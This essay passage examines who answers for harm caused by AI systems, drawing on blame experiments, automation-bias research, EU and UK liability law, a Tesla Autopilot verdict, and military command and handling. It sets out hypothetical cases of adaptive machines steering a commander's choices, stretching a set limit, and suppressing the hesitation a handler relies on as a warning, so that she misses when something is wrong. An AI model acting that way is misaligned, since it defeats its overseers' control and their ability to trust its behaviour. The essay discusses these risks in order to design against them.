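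It also matters who writes the log. The trade publication ComplexDiscovery describes a course that begins with the claim that an AI agent's log is the first draft of its operator's defence. "Operator" here seems to mean the organisation that runs the agent. A supplier could record a controller's fatigue every second but hardly record the filter's decisions at all. An inquiry would then find detailed evidence that she was tired and almost none that the software had hidden the alert. A simple rule would prevent this by barring anyone from using the controller's data against her without also producing the record of what the machine showed her, what it withheld and who had allowed it to.

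## Who answers for harm, and does answering make operators more careful?

A good record can show that the filter hid the altitude alert and who allowed it to do so. People still have to decide how much to blame the controller, and many will form a view before reading the record. Her employer may hope that holding her accountable makes other controllers check their screens more carefully, but there is little evidence that it does.

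### How people divide the blame

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four experiments with 302, 602, 296 and 601 participants. Each participant read about a mistake with loan applications made by a two-member team at a bank. The team was either two people or one person and an AI system, and nothing in the story indicated which member had caused the mistake. Participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to show how much of the responsibility belonged to one human member, who was either the participant or another employee.

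| Experiment and mistake | Person judged | Score with AI teammate | Score with human teammate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: discrimination | Self | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| 2: falsified client finances | Another employee | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 |
| 2: wrong file numbers | Another employee | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| 3: loans clients couldn't repay | Self | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
| 4: discrimination | Another employee | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
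| 4: discrimination | Self | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

People always assigned the human more responsibility when the teammate was an AI. The difference ranged from 7 points to 13 or 14 (the paper gives two figures for the largest difference), and it was about as big for a filing error as for falsified finances. People also assigned themselves more responsibility when they worked with an AI, although in the first experiment they still took slightly less than half.

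Nyilasy and colleagues explain this by perceived autonomy. People see an AI as working within limits set by others, so the human seems to be the one free to decide. In the second experiment, participants' ratings of each team member's autonomy statistically accounted for 5.3 points of an average difference of 12.2. But participants gave these ratings after assigning responsibility, so some may have chosen them to fit their earlier answers. Nyilasy and colleagues found no support for two other explanations, that AI threatens people's self-worth and that people think it lacks a mind.

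All four experiments used imagined bank scenarios, and participants lost nothing by accepting blame. The researchers also did not publish their analysis plans before collecting the data. They think an even split would have been correct, but this isn't obvious. If a machine can have a task but no duty, as Porter and colleagues argue, some person or organisation has to answer for the machine's share. That might be the bank or the developer, but participants couldn't choose either on the slider.

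A study from the previous month seems at first to contradict these results. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told people about an AI system that made money for a user by hacking bank accounts. Participants scored the user and the AI separately, so blaming one more did not require blaming the other less. In one experiment, with about 160 people, the researchers varied who had chosen what:

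| What happened | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to hack accounts | 87 | 47 |
| The user asked for money and the AI chose to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

When the AI chose the harmful method, people blamed it more than the user. They blamed a human who did the same even more. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a person chose to hack, the person's score was 94 and the AI's was 25.

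The two sets of results are compatible if people tend to blame whoever seems to have been free to choose. The hacking stories specified who made the harmful choice, but the bank stories didn't, and participants may have assumed that the human made it. If so, people would probably blame the controller more if they read that "the controller and her display missed the alert" than if they read that the filter removed it.

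How the machine is described can also affect how much people blame its user. In a later experiment, Carro and Lagnado divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user, who had again asked only for money, received a blame score of 28, compared with 50 when the AI was a single system. In another experiment, adding a developer who had skipped safety tests lowered the user's ratings but had little effect on the AI's. These comparisons are between separate groups of participants, but they suggest that a supplier could influence how much people blame the operator just by describing the product differently.

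Advice seems to shift responsibility only slightly. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) found that when people followed advice, observers shifted only 2 to 3 points more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI.

### Does accountability make people check?

People often need a reason to check a machine that is usually right. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students kept an aircraft symbol on target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that alerted them when something needed a response. The aid did not flag six of 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.4 of those six, compared with 0.2 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.9 of them, although they knew the gauges were always accurate.

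Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. That was a good reason to keep the aid, if people could learn to check it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability as a remedy in 2000. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) summarises their finding that people who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions checked the automation more and made better decisions. Accountability for other parts of the task did not have the same benefit. This makes sense, because a controller judged on how quickly she handles traffic has a reason to check less.

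Professional pilots were harder to influence. *Automation bias*, a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that imposing accountability on pilots in a simulator had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But the researchers did not control who felt accountable, so careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel that way.

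Kupfer and colleagues then ran their own experiment with AI advice. Ninety-three people, most of them psychology students, chose five of ten job applicants with help from a dashboard that had misjudged three of the ten. One group read that similar systems make errors and that participants should check all the relevant information. Another read that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision, that they had to verify the dashboard's assessment, and that they would have to explain their reasoning afterwards. A third group received only basic instructions.

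The people who had been warned about errors checked more than the group with basic instructions, while those who had been told they were responsible reported feeling more responsible but did not check more. Across the experiment, people who looked at more of the detailed information tended to choose better applicants.

One explanation is that people learn what to look for from a warning about errors, whereas a reminder of responsibility only makes them aware that they may be blamed later. But each group had only about 30 people, and explaining an imaginary hiring decision to a researcher is much less daunting than appearing before an inquiry. The result is a good reason to doubt that a sentence about responsibility in a training manual will change behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about accountability with real consequences.

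Researchers who study judgement mostly recommend holding people accountable for how they reach a decision rather than for how it turns out, because fear of a bad result can make people think less carefully and stick with failing plans. But participants in Kupfer and colleagues' study expected questions about their reasoning and still did not check more, whereas accountability for performance helped in the 2000 experiment. There are too few studies with automation to say which kind of accountability works better.

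Newer work hasn't settled whether accountability makes operators more careful. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, León, Chiou and Wilkins had 40 people manage resources alongside an AI agent and told half of them to expect to justify their strategy. Accountability increased sharing, but sharing more with an agent is different from checking its work. Another experiment, *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (2026), is testing whether accountability for an AI forecasting tool's errors changes how much people rely on it. It is registered to run until December 2027.

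Making checks easier may be more useful than making people more worried. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. Adding a second person is less promising. Kupfer and colleagues cite a flight-simulation study in which two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone, though teaching people about the bias helped.

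If an adaptive display filters out an alert, the controller can't check it, however accountable she feels. If she fears blame for hidden alerts, the safest choice for her may be to turn the filter off permanently, which would remove its benefits in heavy traffic. Accountability is more likely to improve checking if it also applies to the people who decide what the filter may hide, because they have the time and information to test it.

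### Operator, employer and maker

Courts divide responsibility differently from participants in an experiment, partly because courts have to decide who pays. If an operator's carelessness injures someone, the operator may be liable, but an employer usually has to pay for an employee's negligence at work. The employer may also be at fault, such as for poor training. The maker may be liable for a defective product even without proof that the maker was careless.

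The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, extends this last kind of liability to software, including AI. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still cover older ones. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. The directive's preamble adds that a maker who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes.

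That directly addresses Matthias's responsibility gap. But it wouldn't help the executive stranded in a lift in his example, because the directive covers injury, damage to private property and loss of data, but not lost business.

Makers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably didn't exist when they sold the product. Under the new directive, they can't use this defence if the defect comes from an update within their control or the lack of an update needed for safety. They can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict that defence. It is still unclear how courts will treat something a system learned from one particular user.

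The directive also prevents a maker from paying a victim less because someone else was partly to blame. If a defective filter and a careless controller together caused an accident, an injured passenger could claim the full amount from the filter's maker, which could then try to recover part of it from others.

National law still decides whether the controller or her employer was negligent. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier to prove, but has since withdrawn it, as Medsker and Virmani (2026) note in *The accountability vacuum*. They see the withdrawal as part of a wider retreat from accountability. That seems too bleak for physical injuries, since the new product rules make claims against makers easier, but it is a fairer description of harms those rules don't cover.

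The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the operator more directly. It creates the role of "user-in-charge" for a person who sits in a position to drive while an authorised self-driving feature drives the car. This person is generally immune from prosecution for offences that arise from how the car drives, such as speeding. The company behind the feature answers to the regulator for how the car drives. The user-in-charge must still be ready to take over when the car asks, and loses the immunity if the time allowed for taking over runs out. In 2025 the government said it expected to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

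This is close to Porter and colleagues' idea of a reasonable role, because the law requires something a person can usually do. The law would be harder to apply to a car that adapted its requests to the driver. If the car wrongly estimated that she was alert and gave her less warning, she might lose her immunity because of the car's mistake. A fixed minimum warning time would prevent this.

Victims can be compensated before these questions are settled, because under an earlier Act, from 2018, the insurer pays for accidents that an insured self-driving car causes and can then claim from whoever was at fault. But a policy may exclude injuries to the insured person that result from not installing an update they knew, or should have known, was critical for safety. Owners therefore have some responsibility for keeping the machine up to date.

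Driver assistance is different, because the human is still legally the driver. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami decided a case about a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. A driver using Tesla's Autopilot had reached down for a dropped phone when his car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. Tesla blamed the driver, who had overridden the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let drivers use it on roads it could not handle.

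The jury found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal. The percentages express the jurors' view of fault, not a measurement of how much each party caused the harm. The verdict shows that a maker can share the blame for how people use its product, even when the driver made an obvious mistake, though one verdict doesn't settle the law. Under the EU directive's rule on shared blame, Tesla could not have reduced the victims' compensation by pointing to the driver's 67%.

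### Command

Armed forces need to decide who answers for a machine before they send it out, and they may lose contact with it afterwards. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, propose treating the machine somewhat like a subordinate under "mission command", an approach many Western armies already use. The commander sets the mission's purpose, acceptable risk and limits, and leaves the method to the subordinate. The commander then answers for the mission and its limits without having to supervise each action.

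In a fictional example, a driverless vehicle has to take an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. It offers the commander a fast but exposed route, a partly hidden one, and a slow but well-hidden one. The commander chooses the second and orders the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the only acceptable detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message, but it doesn't get through, and the vehicle takes the detour. The commander learns of this partway through the detour and approves.

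Hepworth and colleagues present this as good initiative, and stopping might well have killed the soldier. But the commander must then answer for a limit that did not hold. As in Gillespie's design, the commander could have set a fail-safe action in advance for when the vehicle lost contact, including how long a detour it could take.

The difficulty grows if the vehicle also learns about the commander. Command works as a basis for accountability only if the commander's intentions are the commander's own. A vehicle that had learned that this commander nearly always picks the middle option could present its preferred route as the middle one. If it had learned that the commander approves small overruns afterwards, it might treat a 5% limit as 7%. The commander would still have chosen the route and set the limit, but the vehicle would have influenced the choice and weakened the limit.

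Hepworth and colleagues give a mild example of behaviour that depends on one person. A supply vehicle keeps following a platoon's sergeant, though nobody ordered it to, because a quirk in its reward function gives too much weight to familiar data. The soldiers might take this for affection. To keep the commander's role meaningful, designers could stop the system from using its model of the commander when it generates options, and make sure past approvals never change a limit.

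### Handling

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, places responsibility on people closer to the machine. He compares opaque AI systems to combat dogs. A handler can't see how a dog reaches a decision, but knows from long experience when it is likely to misbehave. The handler decides when to let it off the leash, and answers for what it then does. Wood wants people who use AI in war to take on the same role.

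Handlers would take part in the system's training, learn what data it used, and try to trick or break it. They could refuse to use it if they thought it too dangerous in the circumstances, even if an officer had ordered them to. They would also help investigate its failures and have a say in its retraining. Wood thinks this familiarity matters more than a technical explanation, particularly when there is no time to read one.

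Wood acknowledges that the comparison with dogs has limits. One faulty AI system can repeat its mistake across many machines at once, which a dog can't do. Soldiers may also become too attached to robots. He cites a report of a soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve one, although such robots are meant to spare soldiers that kind of risk.

Unlike a dog's temperament, a machine's behaviour can change overnight with an update, so that what the handler knows about it is out of date. Wood's proposal to involve handlers in retraining would help with planned changes, but few people outside the armed forces would have the access it requires. A hospital doctor usually can't attend when a diagnostic program is trained, and the man with the care robot certainly can't attend when his robot is. It would be unfair to expect a handler's judgement from people who have had no chance to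 develop it.

A machine that adapts to its handler creates a further problem, because she knows only how it behaves with her. Suppose it learns that she intervenes whenever it hesitates before choosing a target. If its training rewards it for avoiding interruptions, it may stop hesitating, even when it is uncertain. She would then fail to notice that something was wrong, because she relied on the hesitation as a warning.

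Animals can mislead people who know them well in a similar way. In the early 1900s a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. His owner had trained him for years and believed in his ability. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was responding to tiny movements his questioners made without realising it, and that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. Changing the questioner revealed what the owner had missed despite knowing the horse well. Someone deciding whether to rely on a handler's judgement of an adaptive machine could run a similar test by giving the machine to a different handler and checking whether it still behaves as the first handler expects.
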